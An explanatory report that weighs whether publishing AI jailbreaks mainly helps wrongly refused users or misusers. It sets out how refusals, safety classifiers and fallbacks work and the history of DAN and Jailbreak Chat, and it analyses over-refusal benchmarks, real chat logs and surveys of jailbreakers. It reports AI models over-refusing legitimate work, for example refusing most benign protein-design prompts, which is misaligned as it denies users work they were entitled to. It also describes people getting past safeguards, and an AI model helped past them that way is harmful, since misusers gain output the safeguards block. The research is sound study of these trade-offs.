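# Who benefits when AI jailbreaks are published: wrongly refused users and misusers

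## What a jailbreak is, what over-refusal is, and what the claim says

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer most requests, but their developers add safeguards to stop them from helping people do things like write malware or build a weapon. A *refusal* is any case in which the system declines a request, whether through the model itself or a separate filter. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting the system to produce output that its safeguards exist to block. The word comes from smartphones, whose owners "jailbroke" them to install software that the manufacturer did not offer.

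Safeguards also block harmless requests. Researchers call this *over-refusal*, and a single case is a *false refusal*. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *FalseReject* as a frequent by-product of safety training. To reduce it, they assembled 16,000 queries that sound toxic but are harmless, across 44 safety-related categories.

Publishing a jailbreak means making a working one available to anyone, rather than reporting it privately to the developer. Some people use jailbreaks to get past false refusals. One argument is that if the people who use published jailbreaks are mostly customers whom a filter stopped by mistake, then publication fixes a fault in the product and should not be counted as a harm.

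### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, starts as a base model, which has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next. This training isn't meant to make it decline a question about poisons. The model learns to refuse in a second stage. Large numbers of workers teach it when and how to refuse, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Drawing on a *Technology Review* article, Guillaud (2026) adds in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »* that developers reward the model for refusing questions they consider dangerous and penalise it for refusing too many harmless ones.

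After this training, a model will probably refuse a question that resembles the forbidden ones, but it may answer the same question when asked again. Guillaud reports that Ryan McBain, a psychologist who works on health policy, repeatedly asked a leading model the same sensitive questions about suicide. It usually refused but occasionally answered.

Developers therefore put filters around the model. A *safety classifier* is a smaller AI system that screens requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by the developer of Claude, describes classifiers that check both what the user asks and what the model produces. They supplement the model's own trained refusals and a later analysis of usage for patterns of misuse. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks on some Claude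 models cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. No layer catches everything, so developers use several, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

Such filters protect a product that runs on the developer's own computers. An *open-weight model* is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter, including to remove refusals. A person with such a model and a little know-how doesn't need a published jailbreak.

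### Why every filter makes two kinds of error

A filter's only input is text, while the harm in a request usually depends on what the person means to do with the answer. Much knowledge is *dual use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The standard example is a software vulnerability, which a defender must find to fix and an attacker must find to exploit. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the medical example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

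A prompt's wording is a poor guide to the user's purpose. Scale Labs studied refusals of legitimate security defenders and found a model 2.72 times as likely to refuse when the prompt contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even when the user had stated a defensive purpose. The model refused no requests for log analysis, a defensive task that needs few such words.

A better classifier separates harmless from harmful requests more cleanly, but as long as the two overlap, the developer has to choose where to draw the line. With a given classifier, a stricter line lets through fewer harmful requests (false negatives) but blocks more harmless ones (false positives).

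Because misuse is rare, even a good filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a made-up example, 100 of a million requests are harmful, and the filter blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 in every 100 blocked requests are harmless. Much of the appeal of the case for publishing jailbreaks comes from this kind of arithmetic. But the harmless share may be lower among people who then go looking for a jailbreak, because someone set on a crime has more reason to persist than someone who wanted help with homework.

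The term "false refusal" covers trivial cases as well as serious ones. In 2023, Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT which team would win a college basketball tournament, and it refused to answer. Riedl then used a jailbreak to get a prediction, which turned out to be wrong (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*).

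Other false refusals result from policy. The *safety margin* is the set of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic concedes, for example, that a cybersecurity classifier on its Claude Fable 5 model flags some ordinary coding and debugging requests. The company also describes minor jailbreaks, which unblock little beyond the margin, and universal ones, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The case for publication would be strongest for a jailbreak that unblocked only requests in the margin, since nearly all of them would be harmless.

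A *fallback* means sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it outright. In the summer of 2026, someone who asked Fable 5 to interpret a lab result could get an answer from a weaker Claude model. Anthropic expected an August update to make fallbacks much rarer for everyday questions, including those about lab results and symptoms. The user loses only the difference between the two models' answers, which may be nothing for a simple question, so they have less need for a remedy than if they had been refused.

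### How public sharing began

People began sharing jailbreaks within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In December a Reddit user called walkerspider, an electrical engineering student, posted a prompt named DAN, for "Do Anything Now", and by February dozens of others were building their own versions. Getahun (2023) interviewed several of them for *Breaking ChatGPT*. Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, opened Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could post jailbreaks, try them and vote on how well they worked. In March he announced a jailbreak for GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in a post that by his account drew more than 1.4 million views.

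OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts with approval, calling such efforts "democratized red teaming" (red teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and said the company was considering a bounty programme. A spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI encourages people to push the limits of its models but warns, suspends or bans users who keep prompting the models to break its policies.

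People who shared jailbreaks gave mixed reasons. Walkerspider told Getahun that the restrictions were also limiting content that "probably shouldn't have been restricted". David Blunk, who made a later version of DAN, thought the filters had become too restrictive but wanted OpenAI to keep some, and he spoke of a "fun side" to breaking the rules. Another maker, SessionGloomy, told Getahun that he had done it for fun and to see how popular his post would be. He also told Pero, in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, that jailbreaking was a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship".

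In *Why everyone should write jailbreaks*, Albert (2023) gives three motives: to have a thousand people find weaknesses that ten researchers would miss, to expose the choices OpenAI makes when it trains a base model into a product, and to draw outsiders into the debate about AI. Helping wrongly refused users is not among them, and the sample output in his GPT-4 announcement was instructions for hacking someone's computer. He also used jailbreaks to get imitations of Hemingway, which ChatGPT would have written without them, because he preferred the jailbroken prose.

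These accounts come from a few makers talking to journalists or to their own subscribers. They show that complaints about over-refusal were a motive from the start, along with play, ambition and security research. They give little evidence about the far larger number of people who copied the prompts.

### The claim and its four parts

In its strongest form, the claim is that publishing a jailbreak should count as a consumer remedy, like a repair that the manufacturer ought to have made. On this view, developers knowingly block requests that are probably harmless, and a blocked customer has no quick appeal. Customers also can't easily go elsewhere. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output* (2024) argues that most users will end up with one of a few chatbots, so those companies' policies will strongly affect access to information. A published jailbreak gets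 the customer an answer immediately, for free, and without the skill needed to devise one. Skilled attackers gain little, since they can write their own jailbreaks or remove the refusals from an open-weight model.

Two kinds of people figure in this argument. A *legitimate user* is a person whose purpose is lawful and harms nobody, whatever the request looks like. A *misuser* is a person who wants the output in order to harm others or commit a crime, whether a skilled attacker or an ordinary customer. With those terms fixed, the claim comes apart into four propositions that evidence can test:

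1. **False refusals are common.** If systems seldom turn away harmless requests, there is little to remedy.
2. **Many people who jailbreak are legitimate users whom a system refused.** Those who do it for sport may be harmless, but they have no grievance for publication to put right.
3. **Published methods reach and help those users.** The method has to be one that refused users can find, and it has to work still when they find it. Riedl expected a race in which some jailbreaks stop working and people find new ones.
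4. **Misusers gain less from publication than these users do.** The relevant quantity is the *capability gain*, what a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what other available tools already allow.

The claim needs all four. Proof that false refusals are common is not enough, because a product may wrongly refuse people every day while hardly any of them ever look for a jailbreak.

Among those who lean towards publication, the best known is a jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the page for a podcast interview with him, presents guardrails as "security theater", and TWiT, a podcast network, reports his view that users benefit when people publish jailbreak techniques. Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* does not discuss jailbreaks but supports the complaint about refusals, arguing that in private use chatbots should offer context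 instead of refusing outright. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is somewhere in between. In an interview that Pero quotes, he attributes jailbreaking to a lack of user control and expects the need for it to fall as control improves. On the other side, Anthropic has proposed a severity scale on which a jailbreak scores higher if the method is already widely known and available online. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told Pero that there will always be bad actors and that it is OpenAI's duty to police them. Blue41, a site at the Belgian university KU Leuven, says that jailbreaks so far yield little that search engines and textbooks do not, but warns that this will change as models grow more capable.

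### Where the argument slips

Ordinary users and legitimate users are different groups. Many legitimate users are specialists whose work looks alarming, such as virologists and people who test networks for weaknesses. Some developers offer them *verified access*, a programme that loosens safeguards for people who have proved who they are and what they do. Some ordinary customers are misusers. WNYC notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and to make deepfake images of child sexual abuse. This weakens the strong form of the claim, in which the misuser is an expert who needs no help. If publication helps customers who could not write a jailbreak themselves, it helps unskilled misusers in the same way. A user's purpose is also not visible in the prompt, so someone who asks how to make a bomb out of curiosity would get the same answer as someone who intends to build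 one. Shashank Pandey, a 16-year-old jailbreaker whom Pero interviewed, thought it was acceptable to ask out of curiosity, but trailed off when he came to the person who would build the bomb.

The number of people on each side does not determine the size of the harm. Even if legitimate users outnumbered misusers by thousands to one, publication could do more damage than good if each legitimate user saved a few minutes and one misuser did something terrible. Anthropic gave this reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Outsiders may think the company overestimated the danger of its own product, but to dispute the estimate they have to argue about how likely and how bad the misuse would be, and the number of frustrated customers measures neither.

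"Disclosure" can mean either publishing a jailbreak or reporting it privately. Anthropic invites researchers to report suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies. A private report lets the developer fix the flaw but doesn't directly help wrongly refused users. Publication makes the method available to both those users and misusers until the developer fixes the flaw. Albert accepted that flaws exposing users' data should be reported confidentially, but he thought jailbreaks were much less serious. His main reason for publishing was that more people searching would find more weaknesses. However, those people could report what they find privately, so this reason supports publication only if openness attracts people who wouldn't otherwise search, or if developers ignore private reports. Albert wrote that his collaborator had tried to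 contact OpenAI about one of the jailbreaks weeks before he posted it.

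## How often harmless requests are refused in tests

The case for publishing jailbreaks starts from the claim that AI systems often refuse harmless requests. Researchers test this with *over-refusal benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of prompts that look risky but that their makers judge harmless. Current models refuse almost nothing on some of these benchmarks, but a few models refuse most of the prompts on others. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used and how the tester identified refusals.

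### How a benchmark is built and scored

Test makers write or collect harmless prompts whose wording resembles a forbidden request. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a suite of safety tests, gives the example "how to kill a Python process", a question about stopping a computer program. The tester sends each prompt to the model and labels each answer as a refusal or not, usually with a second language model. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model refuses.

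A model that answers everything, including requests for help with a bomb, would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmless requests, so some benchmarks add harmful prompts. XSTest, one of the most used, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) calculates a single error rate by adding the number of safe prompts that the model refuses wholly or partly to the number of unsafe prompts that it fully answers, then dividing by 450.

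The same paper uses a different scoring rule for FalseReject, Zhang and colleagues' collection of toxic-sounding but harmless queries. The judge sorts answers into direct refusals, "safe partial compliance" and full compliance, and counts safe partial compliance as a success. A half-helpful answer can therefore count as a failure on XSTest and a success on FalseReject.

### Why counting refusal phrases goes wrong

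The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", but this can overestimate or underestimate how often a model refuses. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared the opening phrases of answers with the verdicts of two judge models on a large set of harmless and harmful prompts. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway, so phrase counting gave it a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges. Claude Opus 5 tended to refuse in a conversational tone, and phrase counting gave it a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges. GPT-5 mini therefore refused nearly five times as often as Opus 5 by phrase counting, but less than twice as often according to the judges.

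Other checks differ on how large the error is. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested a keyword counter on 160 answers from a model whose internal workings were being altered. The counter found 46 of the 80 refusals and wrongly flagged one other answer. It missed answers that declined without a stock phrase, for example by objecting that a request "perpetuates a harmful stereotype". Some of the altered model's output was meaningless repetition, so the counter would probably miss fewer refusals from an ordinary chatbot. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a smaller error on answers to XSTest's 450 prompts. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of them, and WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals, agreed on 96.3%. The human annotators agreed with one another 89.7% to 95.3% of the time.

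Whether 90% agreement is good enough depends on the refusal rate. If a model refuses half the prompts, an error on one answer in ten hardly matters. If it refuses 2% of them, the errors can easily outnumber the refusals.

Researchers also disagree about what a refusal is. *WildGuard* (2024) doesn't count an answer that first declines and then helps as a refusal, but it does count one that helps with part of a request and declines another part. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) still counts any answer that opens like a standard refusal, whatever follows. A similar rule overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate.

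### XSTest and OR-Bench, then and now

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) calls XSTest the first dedicated over-refusal benchmark. Its 250 handwritten safe prompts, in ten categories, showed that models refused plainly safe requests whose wording resembled unsafe ones. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 prompts. Tests of 32 models found that those with more safety training also tended to refuse harmless requests more often, suggesting that developers were making models safer partly by accepting more over-refusal.

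Both are still in use. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) ran them on small, newly trained models to check that a method for making the models safer had not also made them refuse too much. For the leading commercial models, though, XSTest has little left to measure. In August 2026 Jordan collected 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks and sent each one once to six models through the developers' public APIs. A refusal counted only if both judges, from companies other than the model's own, labelled it as one. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused in its own words on three sets that their makers consider harmless, and the last row gives the share that a separate classifier blocked for Opus 5.

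| | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |
| Blocked by a classifier (Opus 5) | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |

On XSTest, the written refusals range from 0.4% to 2.8%, or one to seven of 250 prompts. On FalseReject, they range from 15.2% to 45.2%. The low XSTest scores may reflect real progress in answering harmless prompts that contain alarming words. They may also reflect the years developers have had to tune their models on prompts that anyone can download. The FalseReject scores suggest that over-refusal is not solved, since the same models, in the same month, refused a large share of another set of prompts that people had labelled harmless.

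The labels are open to dispute. PHTest, another of the ten benchmarks, labels 2,027 prompts harmless and 1,149 controversial. Haiku 4.5 refused 5.7% of the harmless prompts and 20.1% of the controversial ones. Counting every prompt as harmless would have roughly doubled the model's reported over-refusal rate. A defender of stricter filters could argue that some of the FalseReject prompts are controversial too, and the refusal rates alone don't show whether that is true.

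Jordan also asked each refused prompt four more times, leaving out the plainly harmful ones. The models usually refused again. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of the prompts drew a mix of refusals and answers, or 21.8% to 34.5% under a looser way of counting disputed answers. Asking again would help some wrongly refused users, but probably a minority.

### Who or what does the refusing

On OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of OR-Bench, Opus 5 itself refused only 6.2% of prompts, the lowest figure of the six models. But a classifier run by Anthropic stopped another 17.4% before or during the answer, bringing the total to 23.6%, the third-highest. Over the whole collection, including harmful prompts, the classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model refused 790. The other five models had far fewer blocks, with 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a few dozen at most for each Gemini model, and none or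 almost none for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini.

A test based only on the model's written answers would therefore miss half of what an Opus 5 user experiences as refusal. It would also give the model credit for judgement that the product as a whole lacks.

Whether the model or a classifier refuses a request also matters to the user. The model's own refusal depends on the conversation, so explaining one's purpose or rewording the question may change it. Jordan assumes that no further message can reverse a classifier block, and so left these blocks out of the persuasion experiments. A jailbreak that works only on the model's own refusals would not help with the larger group of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that the classifier stopped. Classifier refusals are easier for the developer to reduce, since it can move a threshold, whereas changing how the model itself refuses generally requires more training.

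The classifier blocked a slightly larger share of OR-Bench-Hard's harmless prompts (17.4%) than of the harmful prompts in the StrongREJECT benchmark (16.3%). This is weak evidence against the classifier, because such classifiers usually cover only a few dangerous subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology, and the two benchmarks may cover those subjects to different degrees. Opus 5 itself refused 80.8% of the StrongREJECT prompts, so few got past both the classifier and the model.

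### Biology research prompts

General benchmarks provide little information about how models handle requests from specialists. RefusalBench consists of 141 requests for help with computational protein design, in 47 groups of three that pose nearly the same task with different targets. The benign request targets an ordinary human protein, the borderline one a protein from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use one a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. In May 2026 Weidener and colleagues, who work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and had run into uneven refusals themselves, put each prompt to 19 models five times and used judge models to label the answers.

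The models refused 30.2% of the time overall. Counting partly helpful answers and the few unusable ones as refusals would raise the figure to 47.3%. The paper defines its headline category in two slightly different ways, but the choice changes the total by only about 0.2 percentage points. The 18 models in the main run refused 20.0% of benign prompts, 33.6% of borderline prompts and 41.8% of dual-use prompts.

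Refusal rates varied widely around these averages. Three models refused more than half of the benign prompts: Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (91.5%), Claude Opus 4.7 (76.6%) and GPT-5.5 (57.9%). GPT-5.5 refused benign prompts more often than borderline ones (51.9%), the opposite of what one would expect if its refusals depended on danger. Three other Claude models refused about a third of the benign prompts. The remaining 13 models refused 6% or less, and the median model refused 3%. How often a protein designer is wrongly refused therefore depends mostly on which company's product they use.

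A low refusal rate doesn't show good judgement either. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 plainly harmful prompts that any well-designed model should refuse. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, which refused almost none of the benign prompts, each refused only one of 75 attempts at the harmful ones. The researchers measure how well a model distinguishes benign from dual-use prompts by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign one would score 1, and a model that refused both equally often would score 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, refusing 3.0% of benign and 81.7% of dual-use prompts. Kimi K2.6, which refused nearly everything, scored 0.038.

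The most useful result for the argument about safety margins is the comparison of successive Claude versions. Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, while both refused every dual-use prompt. On this test, the stricter version turned away legitimate researchers far more often without blocking any more dual-use prompts. It may still prevent more misuse in other ways, for instance by withstanding jailbreaks better, which the test didn't measure.

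RefusalBench can't separate the layers as Jordan did, but its results hint at a filter. The judges gave the same reason, "safety policy", for 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models, which suggests that the refusals were a few standard messages more than the result of case-by-case reasoning. Refusal rates also varied with the type of task. With ordinary human proteins as targets, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme.

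Legitimate users are probably refused more often than the refusal rate for benign prompts suggests. The dual-use prompts are also framed as legitimate research, and one asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, a plausible starting point for a treatment. At a 100% refusal rate, no researcher who sends such a request gets an answer.

Refusals can also obstruct safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a trial in which models were asked to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to screen 37 of the 100 harmless sequences and 57 of the 100 toxin stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18 harmless sequences and 71 stand-ins, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 declined none of either.

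### From test prompts to ordinary traffic

The test makers choose prompts because they look risky, and most requests to a chatbot look nothing like them. The percentages therefore don't measure how often models refuse requests in everyday use. Haiku 4.5's 45.2% on FalseReject, for example, doesn't mean that it refuses nearly half of ordinary requests.

Logs of real conversations are closer to ordinary use. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) labelled refusals in two public collections of chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept the requests that an automatic moderation tool scored as more than minimal risk. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 16.3% of 36,410 such requests, and Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model, refused 68% of those it received. These models are long out of date, but the logs also show how much a refusal rate can vary. The same version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4%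 of these requests in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. Since the version was fixed, the rate probably changed because people were asking different things.

Kireyev doesn't say which refusals were wrong, and one example shows why that would be hard to judge. In ten separate conversations, GPT-4 Turbo received the same request for an episode based on the Disney film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. Some readers will see the request as silly fan fiction, and others as something less innocent.

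*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic built to stop help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a trial on real traffic that recorded the classifier's decisions without enforcing them, it flagged 0.05% of traffic, or one in 2,000. The figure for the earlier version was 0.38%, about one in 260. Both figures include correct flags, so the false alarm rates can be no higher. Anthropic measured its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate the rate, because a high one would have counted against the new system.

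Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports no statistically significant rise in refusals for users of Claude's free and Pro plans, but its *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that the earlier classifiers made Claude somewhat more likely to refuse benign questions, which frustrated users. Both can be true if the rise was too small for the first measurement to detect.

A low average rate of wrongful refusals can hide a much higher rate for a few people, such as working chemists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the earlier version, reports tests on harmless chemistry questions from two exams. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions from MMLU, a broad general exam, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder exam that requires expert knowledge. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the rate should fall as the technology improves.

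The 0.05% figure also covers only one subject area and leaves out the model's own refusals. It doesn't apply to products with wider margins, such as Claude Fable 5.

On this evidence, the first proposition holds for some users and products but not for most everyday requests. Even a low refusal rate, however, produces many refusals when volume is high. If people sent 100 million requests a day and one in 2,000 were blocked, that would be 50,000 blocked requests daily.

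### Who is among the blocked

Most of those blocks may well fall on harmless requests, even if the filter is more accurate than the one in the earlier example. Suppose 100 of the same million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It would block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

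If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful instead, the same filter would block 9,500 of them and 4,950 harmless requests, so only 34% of the blocked requests would be harmless. The high figure therefore depends on an assumption about how rare misuse is.

The same calculation applies to the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured. At 0.05%, a million requests produce 500 flags. If 100 of the requests were harmful and the classifier caught 95, the other 405 flags, or 81%, would be mistakes. If 400 were harmful and it caught 380, 24% of the flags would be mistakes. The published rate is compatible with either case.

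In either case, the argument for publication depends on who goes on to look for a jailbreak, and misusers, as noted earlier, have more reason to persist. Suppose the 5,000 harmless and 95 harmful requests each came from a different person. If 1% of the wrongly blocked people and half of the misusers look for a jailbreak, that is about 50 legitimate users and 48 misusers, so legitimate users fall from an overwhelming majority to about half. If 10% of the wrongly blocked people look for one, there are 500 of them and the same 48 misusers, and legitimate users make up more than 90% again.

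Benchmarks can't supply those percentages because they have no users. Kireyev's logs give limited evidence for one older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on requests picked for their risk score. Jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 17.3% of the non-empty messages that people sent after a refusal, compared with 4.6% after an answer. The logs don't record what those people wanted the answers for, and Kireyev warns that both platforms attracted an unusual number of enthusiasts and testers.

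## What surveys and interviews say about who jailbreaks and why

The case for publication depends on four propositions, the second of which is that many people who jailbreak are legitimate users whom a system refused. A 2024 British survey partly supports this. About a quarter of regular chatbot users had tried to get past a refusal, and about half of those wanted information, but the survey didn't record what information they wanted.

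### A survey of regular chatbot users in the UK

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed UK adults who used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot at least once a week. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The group's mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups nearly matched the country's. Of those screened, 1,166 (35.7%) used a chatbot at least weekly, and 1,043 of them completed a five-minute questionnaire. Grosse and Ebert removed 137 who had failed a quality check, answered implausibly fast, or said after all that they didn't use chatbots, which left 906.

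Most of the questions covered security and privacy habits, such as uploading files and sharing passwords, and four dealt with jailbreaking. None of the four used the word, because people may jailbreak a chatbot without thinking of it that way. Participants first said whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused them an answer or a task. Those who said yes then said how they had noticed, whether they had ever tried to get the output anyway, and why. Three volunteers found a draft of these questions unclear, so the researchers rewrote them and tested them on four more people.

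Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking broadly, as any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits. This includes rewording a question that the chatbot had misunderstood as well as pasting in a prompt like DAN. Because of the order of the questions, everyone who reported a jailbreak had already reported a refusal, so the survey can't show what share of jailbreakers started out as refused users.

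Of the 834 people whose answers are reported, 351 (about 42%) had met a refusal, 165 of them more than once. Some of these may not have been safety refusals, since 47 people said they had noticed because the chatbot gave an error. A total of 231 people (28% of the 834 and 25% of all 906) had tried to get past a refusal, 114 of them once and 117 several times. Another 107 had met a refusal and never tried.

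About two in three refused users who answered the follow-up question had tried to get past a refusal at least once. The earlier example assumed far lower rates, but those were for what people do after one block. The survey covers everything a person had ever tried, including rewording a question. It doesn't show how many refused users would search for a published method.

Participants could give more than one motive. The most common was exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries (129 people), followed by entertainment (121) and getting specific information (120). Two people wrote in their own reasons. One was writing a book with the chatbot's help and ran into trouble over a gory scene. The other knew that the chatbot had misread the request and "was doing nothing wrong". Both sound like legitimate users with a fair complaint.

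Men made up 168 of the jailbreakers and women 60, although women were 42% of the sample. Men and women named information as a reason about equally often (85 of the men and 33 of the women). People who rated themselves as good with chatbots were more likely to have tried jailbreaking, but when Grosse and Ebert put age, skill and similar traits into one statistical model, none of them predicted who had tried.

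If the 906 respondents are typical of weekly users, about 9% of UK adults had tried to get past a refusal by mid-2024, and about 5% had done so at least partly for information. Both figures may be somewhat high, since people paid to answer online surveys probably use chatbots more than others do. Even so, jailbreaking in this broad sense is ordinary, and a large minority of the population could have had some reason to want to get around a refusal.

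### Why half is a ceiling

Of the 231 people who had tried jailbreaking, 120 (about 52%) named information. That figure is closer to an upper limit on the share of jailbreakers whom a chatbot had wrongly refused than to an estimate of it.

The main reason is that the question didn't distinguish between kinds of information. Someone checking whether two medicines were safe together would have ticked the same box as someone seeking help with a fraud. Most blocked requests are probably harmless, but the 120 are people who persisted, and misusers are probably overrepresented among them.

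Motives also overlapped. Someone who mainly wanted to see whether the chatbot would provide a bomb recipe could have ticked both "information" and "entertainment". That person may have been harmless, but they lost little when the chatbot refused because they didn't need the answer.

Finally, a refusal can be correct for reasons unrelated to safety. A chatbot that declines to give tomorrow's share prices doesn't have them, so no jailbreak can produce them. Grosse and Ebert suggest that some of the information seeking may reflect the chatbot's poor performance, or frustration with a product that is hard to use, more than its built-in limits.

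The ceiling of 120 may be too low. The novelist with the gory scene wanted a piece of writing, and someone else in the same position might have ticked only "entertainment". If a wrongly refused story counts as a fault in the product, which seems reasonable, such users should be included. The total still could not exceed 231, at least among people who remembered being refused and trying again. The lower figure fits the people the consumer argument is mainly about, those who needed an answer and couldn't get it.

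Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of what they found and suggest "exploring a new technology" instead. If they are right, most jailbreakers are unlikely to do much damage with what they get, but few are the wrongly refused users the second proposition depends on.

### People who attack models for fun or for work

The people who devise jailbreaks are a much smaller group. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) gives the most detailed account of them, based on video interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others, and stopped when further interviews added little. Many interviewees were software engineers or researchers, some at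 Microsoft or Google, but the group also included an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve non-male practitioners, and four agreed to talk.

The interviews produced 1,603 minutes of video, or nearly an hour each, and many included a live demonstration. The study used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from what participants say instead of testing a hypothesis. Inie and colleagues labelled passages of the transcripts with 265 tags and grouped the tags into broader categories. They mostly avoid exact counts, so "most" means more than 14 of the 28 participants and "many" means between 7 and 13.

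Most participants jailbroke models for fun, and curiosity was another strong motive. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in the open. One wanted the public to see that these systems break down against a clever opponent. Some did it for a living or hoped to, and many mentioned getting credit online for a good post.

Several of the goals that participants described were games. A player might try to get the model to give a recipe for methamphetamine, explain how to raise the dead, or explain how to turn the world into paper clips. The player scores by getting the forbidden output. An alarming request is therefore poor evidence that the person wants to act on it, which supports the view that safeguards treat too many users as suspects.

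The interviews are much weaker evidence that jailbreakers are wrongly refused customers. The tags from the first reading include "censorship", "unwanted safety" and "goal: getting around block", but over-refusal is not among the motives in the finished account. It may have mattered little to these participants, or the method may have excluded it. Inie and colleagues mostly set aside ordinary uses of chatbots, so the analysis could have left out a participant who got round a filter to finish a piece of work.

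The study can't establish that jailbreakers are harmless either. The participants said they had no interest in causing harm or breaking the law, but Inie and colleagues concede that people would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They also define the activity as non-malicious, and chose the name "red teaming" partly because the people they studied meant no harm. A criminal who used the same prompts would fall outside the category, so citing the study as proof that jailbreakers mean well would be circular.

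Grosse and Ebert surveyed ordinary weekly users, most of them on ChatGPT, and their answers show how common jailbreaking is. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 enthusiasts and specialists who shared their results. Because these people were chosen for being prominent, the interviews can't show what proportion of jailbreakers have any particular motive. The studies also took place at different times, and few people depended on a chatbot for work in December 2022, so few would have lost much to a refusal. Fun and curiosity are common motives in both samples, but the wish for information stands out only in the survey.

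People who publish jailbreaks mostly do it for fun, but that also matters less than it may seem, because the second proposition is about the people who use them. A prompt posted as a joke would help a wrongly refused pharmacist just as much as one posted out of principle.

### Refused users in newer surveys

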